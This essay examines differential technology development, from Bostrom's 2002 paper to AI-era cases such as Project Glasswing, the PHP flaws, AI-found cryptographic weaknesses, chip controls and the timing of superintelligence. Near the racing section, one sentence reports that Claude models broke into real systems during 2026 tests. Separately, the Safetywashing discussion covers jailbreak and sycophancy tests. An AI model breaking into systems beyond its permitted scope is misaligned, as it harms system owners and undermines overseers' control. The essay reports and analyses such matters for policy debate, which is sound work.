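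Sandbrink and colleagues say the policy is of practical use only if people can anticipate or identify the effects of the technologies concerned and can change the timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. The original 2022 text of *Differential technology development* adds that the policy may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. But according to a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the paper, delay may be difficult unless a single developer or a few coordinating developers are in the lead.

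Sandberg's chapter draws partly on the same work and covers the choice of projects in more detail. A good candidate acts directly on the problem, spreads easily and advances faster with more research funding, and it helps if researchers have neglected it. He expects the policy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are numerous and indirect. This complicates the 2002 paper's proposal, because information technology and superintelligence, two of the things Bostrom most wanted to hasten, are among the most general-purpose technologies.

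Solar power meets Sandberg's conditions. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total volume shipped has doubled, so after ten doublings it would be about a tenth of what it was. Governments and early customers who paid high prices made solar power cheaper for everyone who came later. They also had decades to do it and knew fairly well which danger they were reducing. People developing a defence against an engineered plague might have neither that much time nor that much knowledge of the danger.

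Ordinary markets sometimes put safety first without any such policy. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Several crashes ruined its prospects, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and faced it themselves. Markets do much worse with risks that are slow, hard to measure or borne by strangers, and Nielsen thinks society has to build other institutions for those.

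Over two years, Sandbrink and colleagues made their proposal more modest. In 2022 they called it a principle. The revised abstract describes it as one lens for finding options, which policymakers should then consider more broadly, and not as a substitute for wider governance. In the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) use the title as the policy's new name.

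### Leaky bans and door locks

Nielsen thinks the 2002 paper dismisses partial bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but still benefit him. His main example is nuclear power. Its opponents did not stop it altogether, but they probably made some nuclear technologies so expensive that nobody developed them. If so, public opposition can reduce a technology's commercial potential.

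Nielsen also mentions ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Engineers have told him that competitors would find ASML's lead surprisingly hard to close, and he guesses that closing it might take them well over a decade.

Nuclear plants and chip-making machines are large, expensive and easy to find, and Bostrom had limited his claim to technologies that do not depend on rare materials or large factories. The examples are therefore weak evidence about a weapon that somebody could make in a garage. But Nielsen's general point still holds. If an imperfect ban halves the hazard during a 20-year gap, the risk falls from 33% to 18%, the same reduction as if the defence arrived ten years sooner. Such a ban cannot keep people safe forever, but it only has to reduce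 the risk until the defence arrives. Bostrom may have agreed more than his opening paragraph suggests, since he wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

Blinding lasers are a good example of a weapon that states stopped in advance. In October 1995, when production seemed imminent, states agreed to ban the use of lasers designed to blind people, in a protocol to an existing weapons treaty. The protocol took effect in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it as the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle.

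Sandberg reports that interest in such weapons now appears low. But weapons makers have developed other devices that dazzle people, and these may partly circumvent the protocol. The ban therefore seems to have redirected the technology as well as restrained it.

His survey of past bans helps explain the result. Bans tend to hold when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when a single authority can decide and enforce, and they tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. In the 1990s, the US government failed to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, largely because code is so easy to copy. The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can act on foresight, but these weapons had almost no civilian market, and a violation would injure soldiers without endangering humanity. The example therefore does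 not refute Bostrom's claim about profitable technologies, or show that a ban could hold well enough when one breach would be fatal.

### Which technologies protect people?

Anyone who wants to hasten protective technologies has to know which ones they are. Nielsen gives five examples to show how hard this can be. He has found that well-informed people often call the answer obvious, even though some give the opposite answer to others.

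| Technology | How it might reduce risk | How it might increase risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can retaliate after an attack | Deter other countries from using nuclear weapons | Can devastate a country, and might be adaptable for a first strike |
| Missile shields | Stop incoming missiles | Might tempt the owner to strike first, or provoke a rival |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Might help people keep up with advanced AI | Might give companies or governments influence over people's minds |
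| Vaccines | Protect people from disease | An attacker could protect its own side and spread the disease |
| Geoengineering | Might limit climate change | Might disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies |

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom classes some geoengineering as dangerous and advises against developing forms that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own.

The missile shield is the strongest of the five examples. It brings an adequate defence closer but may raise the hazard in the meantime, so its effect on total risk depends on how the other side reacts. Vaccines are a weaker example, and Nielsen tends to think they clearly reduce risk on balance. A government could answer most of the objection by sharing them.

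One way to reduce the ambiguity is to judge particular designs and policies rather than whole technologies. A vaccine programme that publishes its results and shares its doses is protective in a way that a secret military programme may not be. Nielsen similarly expects brain-computer interfaces to be more or less dangerous depending on who owns them and how secure they are.

Sandberg adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but less often about what would make it safer. This is true of seat belts, but less so of measures that move a danger somewhere else. *Thinking Out Loud* points out that a large car can shift risk onto people in smaller ones, and a flood barrier can increase erosion on neighbouring land.

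People also mispredict the effects of technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, asks what hope anyone else has of predicting how a technology will be used if Cold War military censors could not see the use of stealth.

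He answers that some cases are much easier than others. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Anyone can see the danger in making a deadly virus spread more easily. Foresight works best when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as in these cases, or when the technology improves gradually and spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. But a new technology is easiest to steer when few of the people it will affect have heard of it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

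In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a more ambitious answer to poor foresight, a "tech tree" drawn up by researchers to show in advance where the dangerous technologies lie. It would help regulators, but it might also help anyone looking for a weapon. Nielsen more modestly suggests that people from different backgrounds judge independently whether a line of work really reduces risk, and check again regularly. He remains unsure whether the category is defined well enough to be useful, especially now that funders have begun to base decisions on it.

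### One willing developer

Even if everyone agrees on what is dangerous, one developer who carries on may cause the harm that all the others held back to prevent. That developer need not be malicious. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning groups can each take an action that affects the whole world. Suppose that releasing a certain organism would be a mistake, and that each of ten laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will release it. With 50 laboratories, the chance is 92%.

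Competition adds to the problem. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each advance a technology until they stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. If one firm stops after five years and the other continues for ten, the world faces the same danger as if both had continued for ten.

Restraint by careful developers achieves more when they are ahead. Suppose they could build a weapon in year 10, a reckless laboratory could build it in year 15, and the defence will be ready in year 30. If the careful developers hold back, the time the weapon exists without a defence falls from 20 years to 15. At the 2% annual hazard used earlier, the risk falls from 33% to 26%. Holding back would gain more time if the reckless laboratory had been relying on their published research, and less if it also delayed the defence. A single developer willing to build the weapon therefore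 limits what restraint by others can achieve, but does not always make it useless.

Sandberg points out that the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also favours protective projects, because a good project may need only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of seeing its value, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it. Convergence Analysis gives political reasons for the same preference. People tend to resist attempts to stop research or restrict knowledge, but few oppose a new vaccine or a better sensor, which may be useful even if the expected danger never comes.

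But a funder who can pay for a vaccine's invention may be unable to get it to everyone who needs it. Some dangers may also have no good defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to make than to stop. In that case *T* could be very long, and people would have to keep *h* low throughout. *Thinking Out Loud* adds that if protection is uneven, a country safe behind its own defences may develop dangerous technologies more aggressively than if it were as exposed as everyone else.

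## Differential development applied to artificial intelligence

Differential development is hard to apply to AI because the same system can help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a web server can help an engineer repair it or a criminal break in. Since 2023, companies, funders and governments have tried to favour defenders by paying for safety research, building defences, giving trusted users early access to dangerous models, and restricting the chips that rivals need.

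### Safety research and capability research

The most direct approach is to speed up research that makes AI systems safe, relative to research that makes them powerful. The people who choose projects at AI companies, charities and a few public bodies make that decision. In July 2025, for instance, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. The approach is difficult because the two kinds of research overlap.

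Training from human feedback was developed partly as alignment research and was later used in a commercial product. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. The method is useful for alignment because it lets people teach a system a goal that they can recognize but can't write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year it used the method for ChatGPT, whose success attracted a great deal of investment in AI.

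The training makes models less abusive and less willing to help with crimes. It also makes them more useful, because people prefer answers that are correct, clear and clever. Nielsen, like many others, thinks some alignment work has plausibly hastened superintelligence. In a 2023 essay, Christiano defended the method as a simple first step that better methods would build on. He also thought that avoiding it would only have hidden models' abilities for a while and led to a more abrupt jump later.

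Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace this sort of argument with measurement. They gave 26 chat models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on tests used to measure safety. If they did, a company could improve its safety score just by training a bigger model and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

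In the table, a higher score on each test means a safer model. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
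| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured general ability.

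The choice of measure can change which model appears better calibrated. A model is calibrated if it is right as often as it says it will be. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy because it also rewards being right. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it gets 0.09 on the simplest version of the score, where lower is better. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 80% confidence is badly calibrated, yet it gets 0.07. Anyone using the Brier score to compare the calibration of these two models would pick the wrong one.

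The study's correlation across models does not show that capability alone made them safer, because companies with the most computing power can usually also afford the most safety training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may be quite different for current ones. The results also don't support Ren and colleagues' further claim that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. If a test of alignment mostly measures general ability, researchers need a better test, but the problem may be as serious as the theorists say.

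A cleaner method is to keep the same model and change only its training, as Chen and colleagues did in their test of AI agents. To rule out safetywashing, researchers would have to check that the new training had not raised the model's general ability.

Ren and colleagues' practical advice fits differential development well. They advise researchers to spend less time on faults that bigger models will probably lose, and more on those that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. The exception is a fault that will disappear with scale, but too late. None of these measurements shows whether safety as a whole is improving faster than capability.

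### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He called the idea "d/acc", a play on e/acc. The *d* has several meanings. Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* quotes them as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

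Buterin's version differs from Bostrom's mainly in its emphasis on decentralization. Bostrom was prepared to rely on powerful states and more surveillance, while Buterin worried that an institution strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. He preferred defences that people can use without asking a central authority.

Preferring defensive technologies doesn't settle which technologies are defensive. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit that covered biological defence and cryptocurrency security, but also brain technology and decentralized AI. If anyone can run a model on their own computer, no company can spy on them through it or cut off their access, but nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be good at designing diseases.

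In January 2025 Buterin added two measures aimed at AI itself, summarized in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). The first was legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. The second, which he would turn to only if liability proved too weak, was a "soft pause", a cut of 90–99% in the world's available computing power at a critical moment. He suggested it last a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Large AI chips would need fresh authorization every week from several international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none, so no government could switch off only its rivals' chips.

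A soft pause would slow defensive uses of AI along with offensive ones. It would narrow the gap between them only if the missing defences depended on something other than computing power, such as installing software updates, building sensors or stockpiling protective gear, which could continue while the chips were idle.

The idea has attracted a modest amount of money. In early 2024, Nielsen suggested a venture capital fund for differential development. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, interviewed Buterin and pointed listeners to a "def/acc" programme for founders of defensive companies at the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. The organizers and investors decide what counts as defensive. They can show that people have started companies, but it is much harder to show that those companies made an attack less likely. Software security offers better evidence, because people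 can count the flaws they find and fix.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also delay an attacker's access to a dangerous ability without delaying the defender's. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, called this "differential access" and suggested promoting wide access to low-risk tools, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few trusted defenders.

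Anthropic tried something close to the strictest version on 7 April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model generally. Instead it gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

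The model was good at finding software flaws. It found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It found another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026).

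Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

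Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but the bottleneck remained. Garrity examined the company's public records after almost five months (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer and 202 had a confirmed fix. (Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.) Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious or critical, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he took the numbers from Anthropic's records.

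The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher about the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic public relations move, complained that Anthropic was withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but withholding them also means that outsiders must take much of the evidence on trust.

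A software flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still open to attack. Suppose defenders have a model six months before attackers get a similar one. They use it to find 1,000 flaws, and maintainers can fix 100 a month. When the six months are up, 400 of those flaws remain. If a better model finds 2,000 flaws and the maintainers work no faster, they still fix 600, and 1,400 remain. To fix more flaws in that time, they need more people or better tools for checking and repairing.

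Companies have a better record of fixing flaws in code they own. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to a wider group of security professionals, who apply for one of three levels of access. In each version of the project, a private company has decided who qualifies as a defender.

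### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, partly lost a head start. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that security researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers had known of one of the bugs for two years.

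In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, turned these old bugs into working attacks. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one attack made PHP run out of memory while it was preparing data, so that it later treated the unfinished data as valid. An attacker could then run programs on the server without logging in.

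Calif reported the flaws to the foundation privately, and the process that followed lasted months. The two planned to give repairs to the biggest web hosts before publishing them, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus delayed work on one of the flaws for months.

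The secret came out on 20 October through an anonymous post, a leaked screenshot of the attack tool and a short video (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the bugs were real. PHP released the fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

Some attackers started before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. These attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that when the patches came out, many website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.

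Attempted attacks multiplied after the release, but the mass break-ins many people expected did not follow. By late October Sanabria, a security analyst, had seen successful attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of a real breach, and the publicly available attack programs did not seem to work. Whittaker thinks the private distribution of patches probably protected many servers, and that everyone was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit.

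The gap clearly narrowed for the large hosts, which had the repair before most attackers knew what to look for. For everyone else, it opened on 20 October and lasted until they updated, which some had still not done at the end of the month. It is hard to say how much the secrecy helped, because the attack was difficult to carry out and this protected both groups. A flaw that amateurs could exploit would have been a better test of the secrecy.

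The case also complicates the idea of defensive research, because nobody could exploit the bugs until Calif's defenders, using AI, showed how. If attackers would soon have worked this out themselves, Calif gave the world several useful months to make repairs. Otherwise, its work created the danger that the repairs then had to remove. The attempts of 17 October suggest that attackers would soon have worked it out, unless they had stolen Calif's work.

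### Weak codes and a replacement that was ready

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

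In this case, codes designed to withstand quantum computers already provided a defence. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first standards for them in 2024. These codes use different mathematics, so the new weaknesses do not affect them. Few people had planned for them to protect against this second danger, which is a good argument for keeping more than one kind of code available.

But the world has not finished installing the new codes. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027. Their benefit from moving faster and keeping the methods secret depends on how soon somebody else finds the weaknesses. Suppose, for example, that a hostile group has a 20% chance of finding them each year without secrecy and a 10% chance with it.

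| | Switch takes six years | Switch takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Methods published | 74% | 36% |
| Methods secret | 47% | 19% |

The percentages are the chance that attackers find the weaknesses before the switch is complete. Secrecy and speed both help, and they work best together. (Full publication might also make organizations switch sooner, which the table ignores.)

The assumption that secrecy halves the chance may be too optimistic. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, so a third group with a similar model might find some too. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

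Two companies and one government decided what everyone else would learn. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that such knowledge is becoming their private property. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helped issue the government's warning, protects American codes but also breaks foreign ones, so telling it first informed a possible attacker as well as a defender. Its public advice was also confusing, because on 2 December an NSA notice called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

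It is too early to know whether the warning narrowed the gap for anyone beyond the two companies. The best evidence would be the share of internet traffic and stored data that the new codes protect in a year.

### Restricting chips

Chip controls are meant to slow dangerous AI by limiting the hardware it needs. The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It had already pressed ASML to restrict sales of the machines that make them. The US government sets the controls, but it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and other countries where the equipment is made.

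Chinese companies got round the rules by renting American-designed chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

There is some evidence that the earlier controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But in January 2025, after a delay of only a few months, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. The chip shortage had encouraged its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, but it is unclear how much of that gap is due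 to the controls.

The effects of the November rule have so far only been forecast. Citing unnamed sources, *The Business Times* reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, another Chinese company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot might exaggerate the effect in the hope of getting the rule relaxed, or understate it to reassure investors.

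The controls are a blunt form of differential development because they slow all of a country's AI work, including its safety research and cyber-defences. They therefore resemble Bostrom's exception for "countries we identify as responsible" more than a policy of slowing one dangerous branch of AI.

Chip controls could still help defenders everywhere by delaying the release of powerful open models. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and a user can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If chip controls delayed an openly available equal of Mythos Preview from eight months after the original to fourteen, maintainers would have six more months to repair their software. They might not use that time well, since they had fixed few of the Glasswing findings after five months.

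### When defence becomes a reason to race

Anthropic also said in its announcement of Glasswing that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Critics of the leading companies distrust this kind of reasoning. A company can argue that defenders need the strongest model, that a less careful rival will soon have one, and that it must therefore build its own first. Its rival can argue the same, and the result is an arms race in which each new model is justified as defense. Nielsen makes a similar complaint about alignment. He accepts that companies may need to build better systems to learn how to align them, but thinks this is likely to be strongly destabilizing, because it also leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

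The companies reply that restraint by one developer does not stop the others. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, it is better for the software's owners to learn of a flaw before adversaries do. Anthropic can add that it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, at some cost to itself.

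Each argument can be right under different conditions. In the example from the last section, a reckless laboratory could build a weapon in year 15 and the defence would be ready in year 30, a gap of 15 years. If a careful company races ahead and uses its lead to finish the defence by year 20, but the competition also spurs the reckless laboratory to finish by year 12, the gap shrinks to eight years. If racing brings the defence forward only to year 28 and the weapon to year 10, the gap grows to 18 years. Racing narrows the gap only if it speeds up the defence by more years than it speeds up the weapon. Even then, someone might steal the leader's model, or the model might do harm on its own, as Claude models did when they broke into real systems during tests in 2026.

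Stronger AI models have greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. They have done much less to speed up repairs in open-source software, where most of the delay is now in checking and fixing. Companies have been able to fix thousands of flaws in their own code with a publicly available model. This weakens the defensive case for building a stronger model but does not eliminate it, because the strongest models find flaws that others miss.

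A company that says it is racing for the sake of defence could make that claim easier to test. Before training its next model, it could say how long it will withhold the model from general release, how much it will spend on repairs during that time, and what share of known flaws maintainers must have fixed before it goes further.

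## Whether superintelligence should come early or late

AI companies that say defenders need the strongest model first are repeating an argument from the 2002 paper. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, although he also ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list of ways humanity could go extinct. He has returned several times since to whether superintelligence should come early or late, and his answer depends a good deal on whose interests he counts.

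### The case for speed in 2002

Bostrom gave four reasons for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whatever they do. Once it exists, it could help against many other dangers, for example by advising on policy. It would also speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period of vulnerability. Developing nanotechnology first has no similar advantage, because it would do little to make superintelligence safe.

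He allowed one main exception. Anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploaded human minds rather than artificial intelligence might want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier. Uploading means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence eventually, it may be less dangerous if it arrives later, when people are better prepared.

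Nielsen objects to the third, pointing out that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose a weapon is 10 years away and its defence 30. If AI makes both arrive ten times sooner, the gap shrinks from 20 years to two, and at the 2% annual hazard used earlier the risk falls from 33% to 4%. But if the weapon arrives in one year and the defence still takes 25, because people have to install it all over the world, the gap grows to 24 years and the risk to 38%. The second case is easy to imagine, because in 2026 AI found software flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. Superintelligence could also make the weapons arrive sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, lists nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that a burst of AI-driven progress might create.

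The fourth reason is the best. Molecular manufacturing would presumably produce much faster computers, which would make superintelligence easier to build without making it any safer. This is a reason to develop superintelligence before molecular manufacturing, but not a reason to hurry. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, while AI has advanced quickly, so superintelligence now looks likely to come first anyway.

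Nielsen calls the passage remarkable because it treats work on superintelligence as a protective technology, and he suspects that few people today would agree. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and he wonders whether people's ideas of what is protective simply follow whichever danger they are discussing. Yet he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence for defence will prove essential, which he finds unsettling.

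### Why safety came to outweigh speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. He assumed that an advanced civilization could get 10^42 computing operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. On these assumptions, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 a second. If only biological people count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

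Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now will change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a one-point rise in the chance of losing it all. He therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

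The huge numbers of lives cancel out of this comparison, so the result holds even if a reader doubts the assumptions about simulated minds and the energy of the stars. It still requires counting the happiness of people who may never exist. The comparison also leaves open whether superintelligence should come late. It makes the loss from waiting negligible, so the best date is the one that gives humanity the best chance of survival. Other dangers could still make that date early.

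Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offered a way to compare those dangers by distinguishing state risks, which accumulate with time, from step risks, which come from making a transition. The risk from superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that there is no general presumption for or against postponing such a risk. Bostrom expected a successful transition to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. But he judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk of the transition, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of the book.

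That judgement also changed his view of other technologies. In 2002 he wanted people to pursue information technology as vigorously as possible, but by 2014 he thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects. He expected it to bring superintelligence sooner, let developers succeed by brute force with less understanding, and give small, possibly careless projects a better chance of success.

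Bostrom had also become less sure about uploading. Uploaded people might share human values, and their behaviour might be easier to predict. However, humans are often not very nice, and research on copying the brain might produce a brain-like AI before a faithful copy. Even if uploading succeeded, people might later face a second transition, from uploads to AI. He thought uploading would probably make the first transition safer, but could not say whether it would reduce the total risk of the two transitions.

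### When a year's delay pays

If the aim is humanity's survival, delaying superintelligence by another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the transition by more than the existential risk from other sources during that year. (Strictly, the other risk counts slightly less, because some of the people it killed would have died in the transition anyway.) Suppose that safety research cuts the transition risk by a twentieth each year, and that all other existential risks together come to 0.2% a year.

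| Transition risk now | Transition risk in a year | Chance of survival if people launch now | Chance if they wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

Waiting is better in the first case, because a year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point. In the second case, a year of research lowers it by only a tenth of a point, which is less than the danger of waiting another year.

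Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worked out when to stop waiting. If the transition risk shrinks at a rate *r* and the other risks run at *h* a year, the best moment to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to:

*h*/(*h* + *r*)

If safety improves by 10% a year and other risks (*h*) are 0.1% a year, this threshold is about 1%. A project that starts at a 20% risk would take roughly 29 years to reach it. As long as *h* never falls to zero, people should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because otherwise something else will certainly kill them.

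Binder also noticed that publishing a safety technique could make the world less safe. A government that fears for its own survival will put *h* much higher than humanity as a whole should. If it put *h* at 1% a year, for example, it would launch once the transition risk fell to about 9%. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then lead that government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

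The argument for a long delay depends on a guess that *h* is small, because nobody knows its value. The guide to the 2014 book includes an objection by Kenzi Amodei, based on the absence of visible aliens. If some disaster usually stops civilizations before they spread through space, it is unlikely to be a runaway AI of the kind Bostrom described, because an AI that colonized the galaxy would be as visible as its makers. The disaster would more likely come before AI, and perhaps be something nobody has thought of. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay at home. The obstacle may also lie in the past, if life almost never begins. The objection is a reason to be less confident that *h* is tiny, but it can't be used to estimate *h*.

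### If only people now alive count

The argument in *Astronomical Waste* depends entirely on the value of future generations. Bostrom recognized this at the time, and added that anyone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance the risk of a species-wide disaster against the risk that those people die of old age.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes up that second point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have done.

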